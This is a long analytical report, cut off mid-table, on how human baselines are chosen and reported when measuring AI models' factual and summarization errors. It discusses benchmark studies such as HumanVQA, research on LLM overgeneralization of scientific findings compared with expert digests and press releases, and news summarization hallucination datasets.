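# Choosing human baselines for judging the epistemic failures of AI models

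## What a human baseline is and which choices it contains

A human baseline is the measured performance of a defined group of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI model's performance. Developers cite such baselines when they call a model "near human" or "superhuman", and critics cite them to argue that a model makes mistakes no sensible person would make. The comparison has become hard to avoid because people now use language models for work that people themselves often get wrong, such as summarizing research, diagnosing illness, checking facts, and estimating the probability of future events.

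The same model answers can look good or bad depending on which people they are compared with and the conditions those people work under. In an invented example, a model gets 30% of the questions in a medical test wrong. Specialists with an hour per question and a good library get 10% wrong, so the model errs three times as often as they do. Family doctors working at their usual pace get 30% wrong, which makes the model about as reliable as a family doctor. Members of the public get 50% wrong, so the model is more reliable than they are.

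Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a real example of this in *HumanVQA*. They gave 960 questions about pictures to people and to 20 models that take images as input. Some people saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and learned the question only afterwards. These people got 66.9% right, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models beat them.

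In this report, an epistemic failure is an output that misstates the facts, the content of a source, or how certain something is. Examples include an invented court case, a summary that changes "some patients improved" to "patients improve", and a 95% forecast from a forecaster whose 95% forecasts come true 70% of the time. To find such failures, a researcher needs a reference standard that the answers have to match, such as the source text, the confirmed diagnosis, or the actual outcome.

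The reference standard defines the correct answers, while the human baseline is how well people do against that standard on the same test. People also fall short of the standard, so a model can fail it and still do better than they do. If the model names the confirmed disease in 70 cases out of 100 and doctors name it in 50, the model has 30 epistemic failures and the doctors have 50. The baseline shows that doctors make wrong diagnoses too, but 30 patients still got a wrong diagnosis from the model. The standard and the baseline are easiest to confuse when people write the standard themselves. If an expert's summary counts as correct by definition, the expert scores 100% and no model can do better.

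### The choices inside the number

Most human baselines in AI research come from whoever was easy to recruit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) name graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers (people paid per small task through an online platform, usually without specialist training), and object that an average over such a group hides how widely people differ. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what share of them a model outperforms. This suits questions about general ability but is nearly useless for deciding whether a model reads X-rays well enough, because hardly anyone in such a sample can read them.

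Romero and colleagues use an even wider baseline, the population of the world. They give each test item a difficulty level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of all people who would answer it correctly and B is a base they estimate from data. With B = 10, an item that one person in ten can solve has level 1, and an item that one in a hundred can solve has level 2. Nobody has tested the whole world, so they ask a language model to extrapolate from people who did sit tests, such as the pupils in the international PISA school survey. When they checked the extrapolations against groups with known scores, their best prompt came close. The baseline is still somewhat suspect, because it is used to judge models but rests partly on a model's guesses.

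A human baseline also involves a choice of access conditions, which are the time, tools, sources and colleagues that a person or model may use during the test. In the picture questions, time alone made a large difference, and on one of the ten benchmarks the gap between viewing conditions reached 24 points. Yet of 101 benchmark reports that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one mentioned a time limit for its human participants. Kang and colleagues add that the original studies may have been careful but badly documented. For V\*, a benchmark that asks about fine detail in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. In the audit's own experiment, human accuracy reached at most 60.6%, on a sample of the items and with no way to zoom in.

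Access conditions now also need to cover AI assistance. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI agents for business tasks, the human participants had a soft limit of four hours and could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so the human figure describes people equipped with AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, tried to isolate human judgement. A model wrote the code for the human experts, but they had to design the experiments and interpret the results without AI help. Anyone who quotes either figure as "human performance" should say what AI help was allowed.

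Incentives matter because people paid a fixed sum per item earn more by hurrying. The human scores for SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, came partly from workers paid $3.60 an hour and partly from workers paid $23.75, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). TasteVal paid its experts to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to describe how they recruited their human sample and elicited its performance. Bored, underpaid participants set a low baseline, which makes a model look better in a product announcement and more dangerous in a safety report.

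Item selection, meaning how researchers choose the texts, patient cases or questions, can change a human score even when the people stay the same. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) was designed to contain tasks that people find easy. Four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks, and the average person got 80.3% right. Tasks that fewer than three of the four had solved were then removed, along with some others, leaving 136. The same people had scored 90.8% on those, so selection alone cut the human error rate by about half, and no remaining task could have a human score below 75%. This is sensible for a test of easy tasks, though a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower than 90.8%. Keeping only the questions that some current model gets wrong lowers that model's score instead.

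Question format also affects the baseline. When Kang and colleagues switched from two answer options per question to the two to five in the original benchmarks, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

Some human scores belong to no individual person. An aggregate baseline combines several people's answers, for example by majority vote or by taking the median forecast. Suppose five people each answer correctly 70% of the time, and suppose their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three of the five are right is then

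10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If five people each err on 30% of the questions and their vote errs on 16%, a model that errs on 25% beats each person but loses to the vote. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so voting helps them less than this. Using the best of several attempts also raises the baseline. *TasteVal* had at least two experts try each task and used the higher score as its expert baseline, which is therefore higher than a typical expert of that kind would score.

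Where no answer key exists, someone has to judge the answers, and the judge may favour one side. Blinded rating, in which the judge does not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, removes the most obvious form of this bias. A subtler bias can arise when only one side's answers get a second review. For *Humanity's First Exam*, an independent reviewer checked the human answers and separated real mistakes from those caused by faulty or ambiguous questions. This is good practice, but if a test gave people's answers this review and scored the model's with an automatic script, the two error rates would measure different things.

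The last choice is when to collect the human data. Many benchmarks use a frozen baseline, a human score collected once and reused against later models, which becomes outdated as knowledge and working habits change. Newly collected data may include work done with AI help. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) measured models against the five fastest human solvers of problems on a popular mathematics and programming site. Those problems appeared between May 2025 and April 2026, when AI tools were widespread, so some of the fastest solvers may have used them. The fastest five are also a small fraction of the people who solve such problems.

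### Three questions that need different baselines

Whether each of these choices is right depends on what the comparison is for. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) lists five purposes that comparisons between minds can serve, from clarifying what "intelligence" means to finding substitutes for human labour, and warns that these purposes conflict. For judging epistemic failures, three narrower questions matter most.

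*Would the person who would otherwise do the job make fewer errors than the model?* The baseline for this question is that person working under ordinary conditions, such as a family doctor with ten minutes per patient or a desk editor with a deadline. Sometimes the realistic alternative to the model is a web search, or nobody doing the job at all. The comparison requires a measure of typical performance, which a sample of exceptional people can't provide. Burnell and colleagues insist that tests of general abilities, including those in their own framework, cannot replace evaluating a system in the workflow where people will use it.

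A baseline meant to show how good the best people can get needs selected experts with generous time, pay and tools. In forecasting, the usual choice is superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A model that does worse than such a group may still do better than nearly everyone else. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top score because it is hard to quantify the uncertainty around a maximum, and the top score tends to rise as more people try.

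To judge whether a model fails in the way people do, a researcher needs the answers to each item, not just error rates, because two test-takers can each miss 30% of the questions without missing any of the same ones. Kang and colleagues count the items that the model gets right and the human majority gets wrong, or the reverse, then divide by the number they would expect if the model's errors fell at random. A ratio of 1 matches chance, and a lower ratio means that the model and people tend to miss the same items. For SigLIP, an older model, random errors would have produced about 430 disagreements with the people who only glimpsed the pictures, and the actual number was about 370. Older models of its type, which process image and question separately, resembled the people who glimpsed the pictures most, though hardly more than the models' accuracy alone would predict. Models that process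 image and question together resembled the people who took their time, and did so more than accuracy alone would predict.

People and models can also differ when both give the right answer. An essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote from late 2025, describes a test in which solvers had to complete grid puzzles and state the rule behind each one. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models' rules were wrong or fitted the examples through an irrelevant feature, such as the code numbers that stood for colours. A score based on grids alone would have counted these answers as successes.

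The answers to the three questions can easily differ for the same model. It might make fewer errors than the family doctor, more than the best specialists, and some that no doctor would make. The errors no doctor would make matter in practice because a colleague who checks the model's work will look first where people usually make mistakes, and so may miss them.

### Fair tests and what they leave out

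Most of the theory of fair comparison concerns the third question, and it starts from a distinction in linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested, given the limits of its memory, attention or eyesight. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to AI, drawing on developmental psychology. When psychologists show babies objects that float in mid-air without support, the babies stare longer, as though surprised. They know that things fall, but their clumsiness hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

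Firestone therefore asks for "species-fair" tests and describes three ways to get them. The first is to put human limits on the machine. When researchers added a simulated retina to image-recognition networks, the alterations needed to fool the networks then fooled people as well, at least at a brief glance. The second is to put the machine's limits on people. Some networks, which must choose from a fixed list of labels and cannot answer "a pattern of stripes", label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same patterns and a short list of labels, people agreed with the networks more often than chance would allow. The third is to give each side its own version of the task, for instance by letting a network select the image fragments most informative to it instead of giving it fragments that suit human eyes.

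The example of the fixed list applies directly to epistemic failures. A multiple-choice test with no "unsure" option turns doubt into a false statement, whether a model or a doctor takes it. The comparison is also unfair if only the doctor may say "I would order another scan."

Some gaps between people and machines remain even when the test is fair. Firestone's example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image networks performed at or near chance on this task. On one such problem, the best of them had not learned the rule after a million examples, while people needed six. Poor eyesight or a restricted list of answers could not explain the gap, so Firestone takes it as a real difference in competence between people and the networks of that period.

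Buckner is more worried about the human side of the comparison. He uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of defining a mental ability by the way humans show it and exaggerating how well humans do. In animal research, for example, experimenters tested children on a caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then compared the results as if the settings made no difference. AI researchers laughed at a program that learned to steer a boat in circles to collect bonus points without ever finishing the race, though human players of *Fallout 4* have spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues for the same sort of reason. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner adds the mismatch of comparing a machine's quick verdict with a person's considered one. The equivalent mistake in judging epistemic failures is to compare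 a model with an imagined expert who reads every paper to the end and never misremembers a figure. Measuring how people actually perform corrects this mistake, and that is the best argument for having human baselines.

Buckner also has a doubt about Firestone's approach, because people can define a competence in different ways and may then mistake a disagreement about values for one about facts. Critics who say a system lacks "real" or "genuine" understanding can tighten their definition of understanding each time a system meets it.

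Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, carry the argument over to language models. They define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard of success under fair testing conditions, which avoids any appeal to human-style knowledge, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide it:

- The test may demand something extra. A model can reliably assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied" and still do badly when a tester asks it which sentence is better English.
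- The model may have too little room to compute. Many models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they may write out intermediate steps, much as a student does with pen and paper.
- One process inside the model may interfere with another. Small networks that had learned a general method for a kind of addition went on making errors for a while, because memorized answers got in the way.

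Their clearest example of an unfair comparison is an experiment that found people better than models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Lampinen noticed in 2024 that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

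The weak point of this argument is deciding which demands of a task count as "extra". Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT models on letter puzzles such as "abc becomes abd, so what does pqrs become?", and then repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models' grasp of analogy was fragile. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models of the time could not do reliably without tools, and that counting is a separate skill from analogy. Millière and Rathkopf side with the reply. But a person solving the puzzle has to keep track of positions too, and a defender who can call any troublesome step "auxiliary" can explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf accept that behaviour alone will sometimes not settle such disputes, and would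 look inside the model for a working mechanism that something else suppresses. Nobody can yet do that routinely for the sort of failure that matters here, such as an invented citation or a missed diagnosis.

They identify a second bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", which means refusing to credit a model with an ability because it uses a method that people do not. They answer the objection that human thought is the only yardstick available by saying that it is a good starting point but should not end up as a requirement.

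None of this changes what happens to the user. A patient who receives a wrong dose is harmed by the answer the model gave, even if the model would have got it right with three worked examples in the prompt. Firestone explicitly addresses how far machines resemble minds, which he keeps separate from the engineering aim of building them. A carefully equalized test can mislead someone deciding who should do the job. If a hospital's chatbot runs without worked examples, a test that supplies them measures a product the hospital does not have. Burnell and colleagues likewise argue for evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use.

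Measuring a model's competence still has some practical use. If a few examples or more computing time would remove an error, the hospital has an easy fix. If not, it needs a different model or a person to check the answers. The requirement to measure actual performance also applies to the doctors as well as the chatbot. If a hospital tests its chatbot exactly as patients will use it, but compares it with doctors who were given a free afternoon and a library, it still won't know whether its patients would be better off asking the doctor on duty.

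## Summaries of research papers: expert digests or other human writers

Anyone can check a summary of a research paper against the paper itself. Choosing a human baseline is harder because researchers, doctors, journalists and university press officers all summarize research, but they write for different readers and have different temptations to exaggerate.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether language models make findings sound broader than the original papers do. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Four of the models were already in wide use when the study began in January 2024. They added the other six, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in March 2025. All ten are now several generations old, so their error rates are weak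 evidence about the models people use today.

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three features that broaden a result:

- A *generic* statement is a present-tense claim about a whole category, with no number or word such as "many" to limit it. An example is "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense result turns "the treatment was effective in this study" into "the treatment is effective".
- Advice to act turns "patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder benefit from this therapy" into "doctors should recommend this therapy".

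A text counts as "generalized" if it has at least one of these features and "restricted" if it has none. A model overgeneralizes when it writes a generalized summary of a restricted source.

The changes they caught range from serious to slight, but each altered summary counts as one overgeneralization. One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", which drops the doses and the period and adds the word "safe". In a slighter change, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not" significantly increase premature heartbeats, where the abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of them than avoiding caffeine.

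Two experts in text analysis and science communication coded the texts. As a check, a third researcher coded 100 of them without knowing who or what had written each one. Peters and Chin-Yee describe only this third coder as blinded. Agreement was high (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and the coding rules are mechanical enough to leave little room for favouritism.

### How the models changed the abstracts

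Before any model summarized them, 20 of the 100 source abstracts from medical journals were generalized, as were 88 of the 100 from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which left little room for a model to make the second group broader. When GPT-4 Turbo was simply asked to summarize all 200, it produced 33 more generalized texts than the 108 among the sources, and 30 of the 33 came from the medical half. A test that used only the science journals would have missed most of this increase.

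The results for medical abstracts are therefore the clearest. The table shows the share of texts that were generalized, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
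| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

These percentages are net figures. After the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the medical abstracts and narrowed 3, which raised the number of generalized abstracts from 20 to 65. Since 20 were already generalized, a model could broaden at most 80, and LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71.

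Asking for accuracy made summaries more likely to be generalized for every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, though they add that nobody has tested the idea on models. A simpler explanation may be that the models wrote longer summaries when asked to be accurate. One broad sentence is enough to mark a whole summary as generalized, and the statistical analysis does not adjust for length. Prompting the models instead to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

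None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the source abstracts. Claude 2 produced 19 generalized texts, against the sources' 20. The result is less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because 40% of its texts were generalized, twice the sources' share. That is almost the same as the share for ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the six models that overgeneralized. The p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one) was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. Peters and Chin-Yee had set a stricter cut-off of 0.025 because they were running several tests, and neither model meets it.

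### The expert digests

Peters and Chin-Yee took their human baseline from *NEJM Journal Watch*, now called *NEJM Clinician*, in which medical experts summarize new research for practising doctors. They collected 100 full-length articles on clinical studies, along with the digest of each, and had models summarize the same articles. The digests did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized, but the models' summaries did. The odds that a model's summary was generalized were 4.85 times the odds for a digest.

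This comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. It left out Claude, which had stayed closest to the abstracts, so the result cannot be generalized to all language models. The figure of 4.85 also pools six sets of 100 summaries, four of which came from GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the three models. The separate odds ratios range from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, used through its API, to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. Even three runs of ChatGPT-4 on the same articles gave different odds ratios of 3.5, 3.2 and 6.5.

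An odds ratio of 4.85 does not mean "4.85 times as likely". The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). Suppose that 20% of the human digests were generalized. Their odds would be 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and 4.85 times those odds is 1.21. To turn odds back into a probability, one divides them by one plus the odds:

1.21 / (1 + 1.21) ≈ 0.55.

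The models' rate would then be 55%, which is 2.7 times the 20% rate rather than nearly five times. The two measures almost agree for rare events, since a rate of 1% would rise to 4.7%, but they differ more as the event becomes more common.

Generalized claims are very common in expert digests. In *Hasty generalizations and generics in medical research*, Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee (2024) found them in 79 (55%) of 143 *Journal Watch* digests published between January 2022 and May 2023. This set probably includes many of the digests in the later comparison, which covered the same four medical journals and used articles going backwards from May 2023. If the digests in that comparison had the same 55% rate, the odds ratio implies a rate of about 86% for the models, only 1.6 times as high. This conversion is approximate because the regression behind the odds ratio compares summaries of the same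 article, not overall percentages.

That makes the gap sound small, but it looks larger if one counts the summaries that avoided broad claims. On the same estimate, 45% of the experts' digests and 14% of the models' summaries did so, which makes the experts about three times as likely to avoid them. The odds ratio gives the same size of gap whichever outcome one counts, which is a good reason for statisticians to use it. But a reader who wants to know how often a summary will be too broad still needs the percentages.

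Peters and Chin-Yee treat odds ratios as multiples of likelihood. They write that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times more likely than the abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, but the shares in the table are 89% and 20%, a ratio of about 4.5. Utrecht University's news item about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, repeats that chatbots were "nearly five times as likely" as people to generalize broadly. It also reports "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That figure comes from one model with one prompt, and the coders measured how broad the claims were, not whether they were true.

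### Other people who write summaries

Experts writing for other experts are a demanding baseline. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that university media offices and marketing departments have stronger incentives to hype research and may overgeneralize more often. They also did not assign the models a role, so the models were not told who would read their summaries, while the experts knew they were writing for doctors.

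Expert digests are the right comparison for a doctor who would otherwise read *Journal Watch*. Most people never see it, and without a chatbot they would learn about a new study from a news story, a press release or perhaps the plain-language summary that some journals print beside the abstract.

The usual reference for press releases is a 2014 *BMJ* study by Petroc Sumner and colleagues, which compared releases from leading British universities with the journal articles behind them. According to Peters, Sherling and Chin-Yee, it found exaggerated conclusions in up to 40% of medical press releases and no evidence that exaggeration led to more news coverage.

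This 40% is not directly comparable with the estimated 86% for the models or the 55% for the *Journal Watch* experts, because the rates count different things. Sumner's group looked for releases that went further than the paper, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or giving more direct advice. The 55% includes digests that faithfully repeat a broad claim the article had already made. A direct comparison would suggest that press officers do better than the models, but it would also make them more careful than the experts, which is the opposite of what Peters and Chin-Yee expect.

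The choice of papers also matters. In the 2024 review, 84% of articles in the *Lancet* contained generalized claims, compared with 19% in *JAMA*. *JAMA* tells its authors to avoid overgeneralization, while the *Lancet* asks them for a "general interpretation" of their results. Faithful summaries of *Lancet* papers will therefore contain generalized claims much more often than faithful summaries of *JAMA* papers. To compare press officers with models, someone would have to collect press releases about the same 100 articles and code them by the same rules.

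The ranking reverses when the baseline is the papers' own authors. In *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research*, Rinderknecht and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write lay summaries of 204 articles from the title, abstract and keywords. The articles came from the journal *Cancers*, which requires a lay summary with every paper. Two experts, who didn't know who had written each summary, rated how well it matched the abstract and keywords on a five-point scale. At least one expert gave a score below four ("good") to 25 of the authors' summaries, but to only 4 of ChatGPT-4's when it worked from the journal's guidelines, and only 2 when it was also told to write as readably as possible.

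The headline gap is much wider. Rinderknecht and colleagues classed 79% of the summaries from the longer prompt as "high quality", against 5% of the author-written summaries. A high-quality summary had to be accurate, reach a minimum score on a standard readability formula, and contain between 120 and 150 words. The author-written summaries had a median of 117 words, so many failed for being too short. The longer prompt also included the name of the readability formula and an instruction to score as high as possible on it. Most of the gap therefore comes from length and reading ease, so the accuracy ratings are the better guide to epistemic failures.

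Even those ratings favour the model a little. ChatGPT-4 worked from the abstract, and the raters checked its summary against that abstract. The authors knew the whole study, so they could lose a point for including something true that the abstract left out. Many scientists also have no training in writing for the public, and they probably don't put their best effort into a compulsory lay summary. Their summaries are still a fair baseline, because they are the ones patients get.

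The accuracy scale, however, does little to measure scope. It covers factual errors and missing information together, and a summary could earn four points with details "slightly simplified". A change from "was effective" to "is effective" might not lower the score. ChatGPT-4 could therefore do better than the authors in Rinderknecht's study and worse than the *Journal Watch* experts in the other study without contradiction. Peters and Chin-Yee say their result challenges the finding by Van Veen and colleagues that the best adapted models summarized clinical texts better than medical experts, but that study also used different texts and measures.

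### Is a broader summary a mistake?

Matt Grawitch, who writes an online series on AI and human decision making, doubts that the coded changes are errors. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, he argues that Peters and Chin-Yee have detected a difference between genres. Abstracts are meant to be short and cautious, while discussion sections are supposed to go further and explain what the results might mean, and readers expect a summary to do some of that too. If the abstract sets the limit on what a summary may claim, any interpretation counts against the model, and the coding has no principled way to tell exaggeration from reasonable inference. Grawitch accepts the evidence that models depart from the wording of abstracts, but would call it a finding about "textual fidelity" rather than distorted knowledge.

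Peters and Chin-Yee already reply to this in their paper. They agree that broad statements can be well supported and useful, partly because the public wants to know what a result means for them now. They did not judge whether any particular claim was warranted. They argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get its claims at their original scope, so a broader claim is a failure even if it is true.

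This seems right for a plain request, and some of the summaries show why better than the general argument does. According to one abstract, a procedure (TADV) to restore blood flow in threatened limbs "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional surgical option. DeepSeek wrote that "the study concluded that TADV is a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients. The study concluded only that surgeons could do the operation safely, while DeepSeek's summary made the stronger claim that the treatment was effective. Whatever the genre of the summary, a reader who trusts the words "the study concluded" is misinformed about the source.

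Grawitch's complaint about abstracts also applies less to the human comparison, because the models summarized full articles, including the discussion sections. The odds that a model's summary was generalized were still 6.7 times the odds for the article, even though a long article has far more sentences in which to make at least one broad claim. The *Journal Watch* digests are summaries too, and they were generalized about as often as the articles. So summarizing does not by itself force a writer to broaden the claims, though these digests are written for doctors, who may need less interpretation than other readers.

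The evidence is mixed on whether abstracts are more cautious than the rest of a paper. Peters and his co-authors found generalized claims in 54% of the full medical articles in their 2024 review, but in only 20% of the medical abstracts in their 2025 study. The samples differ, though, and an abstract has less room for a broad claim. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found nearly the reverse. A language model rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each paper stated its main result in different sections. The claim was weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals, and about equally strong across sections in the other two. Both findings could hold if discussion sections include caveats about the main result but make sweeping claims elsewhere. Thelwall used one model as the only judge, which is reasonable for studying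 how models read papers but is weaker evidence about how people would read them.

The genre objection is strongest for the small changes in tense. If readers take "coffee does not increase premature heartbeats" and "coffee did not increase premature heartbeats" to mean the same thing, it is pedantic to count the difference as an overgeneralization.

### How readers take a generic claim

Readers take generic claims to apply more widely than past-tense or hedged ones. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of..."), a past-tense version, and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely the finding applied, on a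 five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower than generics, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. These differences are modest, but they are in the direction Peters and Chin-Yee assumed in their coding.

Readers also interpreted the same generic differently. Biomedical researchers rated generics about half a point lower than laypeople did, and psychologists about a third of a point lower. Experts who read "the drug reduces mortality" in a text written for them will fill in some of the missing limits, which lay readers are less likely to do. A generic in *Journal Watch* is therefore probably less misleading than the same sentence in a chatbot's answer to a patient, although both count equally in a tally of broad sentences.

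The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, in 50 separate runs each. They had predicted that laypeople would read the claims more broadly than the models, but the models gave the highest ratings. ChatGPT-5 rated generics 0.25 points higher than the laypeople did and about 0.73 points higher than the biomedical researchers did, so its apparent error almost triples when scientists replace the public as the baseline. Neither group's ratings can be taken as correct, because nobody had established how widely each of the 18 findings applies.

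Participants also chose the wording they thought best for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its runs, often because it was "clearer" for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. But an earlier DeepSeek model had produced some of the broadest summaries in the 2025 study, so a model's stated preference may not reliably predict how it writes.

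Fifty runs of one model are also quite different from fifty people, because they measure how consistently that model answers, and a new version could shift all fifty at once. The result fits one of Peters and Chin-Yee's explanations for overgeneralization, that people who rate answers during a model's training may reward confident and widely applicable ones. But it doesn't test that explanation, because nobody varied the training.

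### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2025 study, including its coding of scope and its expert digests, on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own paper with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably get the same kinds of generalization. Grawitch calls this result anecdotal, and a test on one paper is weak evidence of how often models generalize in these ways. The result is still a reason not to quote the figures for ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3 as if they described current systems.

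The nearest large comparison is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of its five collections, SciNews, pairs research papers with accounts for a general audience. Crowd workers who didn't know where the summaries came from ranked the human summary above the model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the collection. The human summaries also scored higher for faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence. Faithfulness covers invented facts and distortions as well as scope, so these results cannot show whether the newer models still broaden findings by changing "was" to "is".

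Liu and colleagues also used automatic fact-checking methods, which break each summary into claims and check them one by one. The human science writers scored below the average of the five models when these methods checked claims only against the source paper, but came out ahead when the methods used outside knowledge instead. Liu and colleagues attribute this to human writers more often adding true background that helps readers understand the paper, which a check against the paper alone counts as an error, while the models' additions were more often fabricated.

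## News: dataset summaries, paid freelancers and audits with no human comparison

Researchers who study news summaries have the same difficulty with true background information. For years they also had a worse problem, because the "human summaries" in their standard tests were sentences that journalists had written for another purpose. Training a summarization system took hundreds of thousands of articles, each with a summary. Hiring people to write that many summaries would have been very expensive, so researchers used text that news websites had already published.

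CNN/Daily Mail, one of the two most popular news summary datasets, uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on the two outlets' websites as summaries. The other, XSum, consists of 226,711 BBC articles, each with its introductory sentence removed and used as a summary of the rest.

Highlights are separate points, so they read oddly when joined into a paragraph. In one *Daily Mail* set about a "rare tote" recommended as an investment, the brand, Hermes, appears only in the last line. The problem with XSum matters more for judging epistemic failures. A journalist who gives a full name, job title or date in the opening sentence has no need to repeat it. When researchers remove that sentence to use as the summary, the fact is missing from the rest of the article, and the journalist seems to have invented it.

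*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) measured how often this happens. Three trained annotators compared each of 500 randomly chosen XSum articles with the BBC's sentence and with summaries by four models. They looked for *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misrepresent something in the article, and *extrinsic* ones, which add something the article does not contain. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in it.

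By this definition, 76.9% of the BBC's sentences contained a hallucination. Extrinsic ones appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic ones in 7.4%, with some overlap. For example, one sentence gave the year of a London mayoral election as 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the rest of the article. The best of the four models had hallucinations of either kind in 73.1% of its summaries, slightly fewer than the BBC's journalists, but it had intrinsic ones in 16.9%, more than twice their rate.

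The ranking changes if summaries are judged against the truth instead of the article. Maynez and colleagues accept true additions from background knowledge, so they had annotators check the models' hallucinated summaries with Wikipedia and Google. Accepting the true ones lowers the best model's failure rate only from 73.1% to 65.3%. The researchers presumed that the journalists' sentences were factual and did not check them, so the human baseline for factual errors is an assumption. If it is correct, the journalists' rate falls from 76.9% to zero.

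### Paying for a better baseline

By the time language models could summarize on request, these sentences were the usual human standard. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) tested whether they were good enough for that role in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. The researchers took 100 articles from each collection and paid crowd workers $15 an hour to rate the original human summaries along with summaries by ten language models and two older systems. Three workers rated each summary, judging whether it was faithful to the article (yes or no) and scoring its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5.

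The table compares the human summaries with those of Instruct Davinci, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The freelancers' row comes from a later stage of the study, when freelance writers summarized some of the same articles. The last row combines the model's earlier ratings on the two collections.

| Summaries | Rated faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
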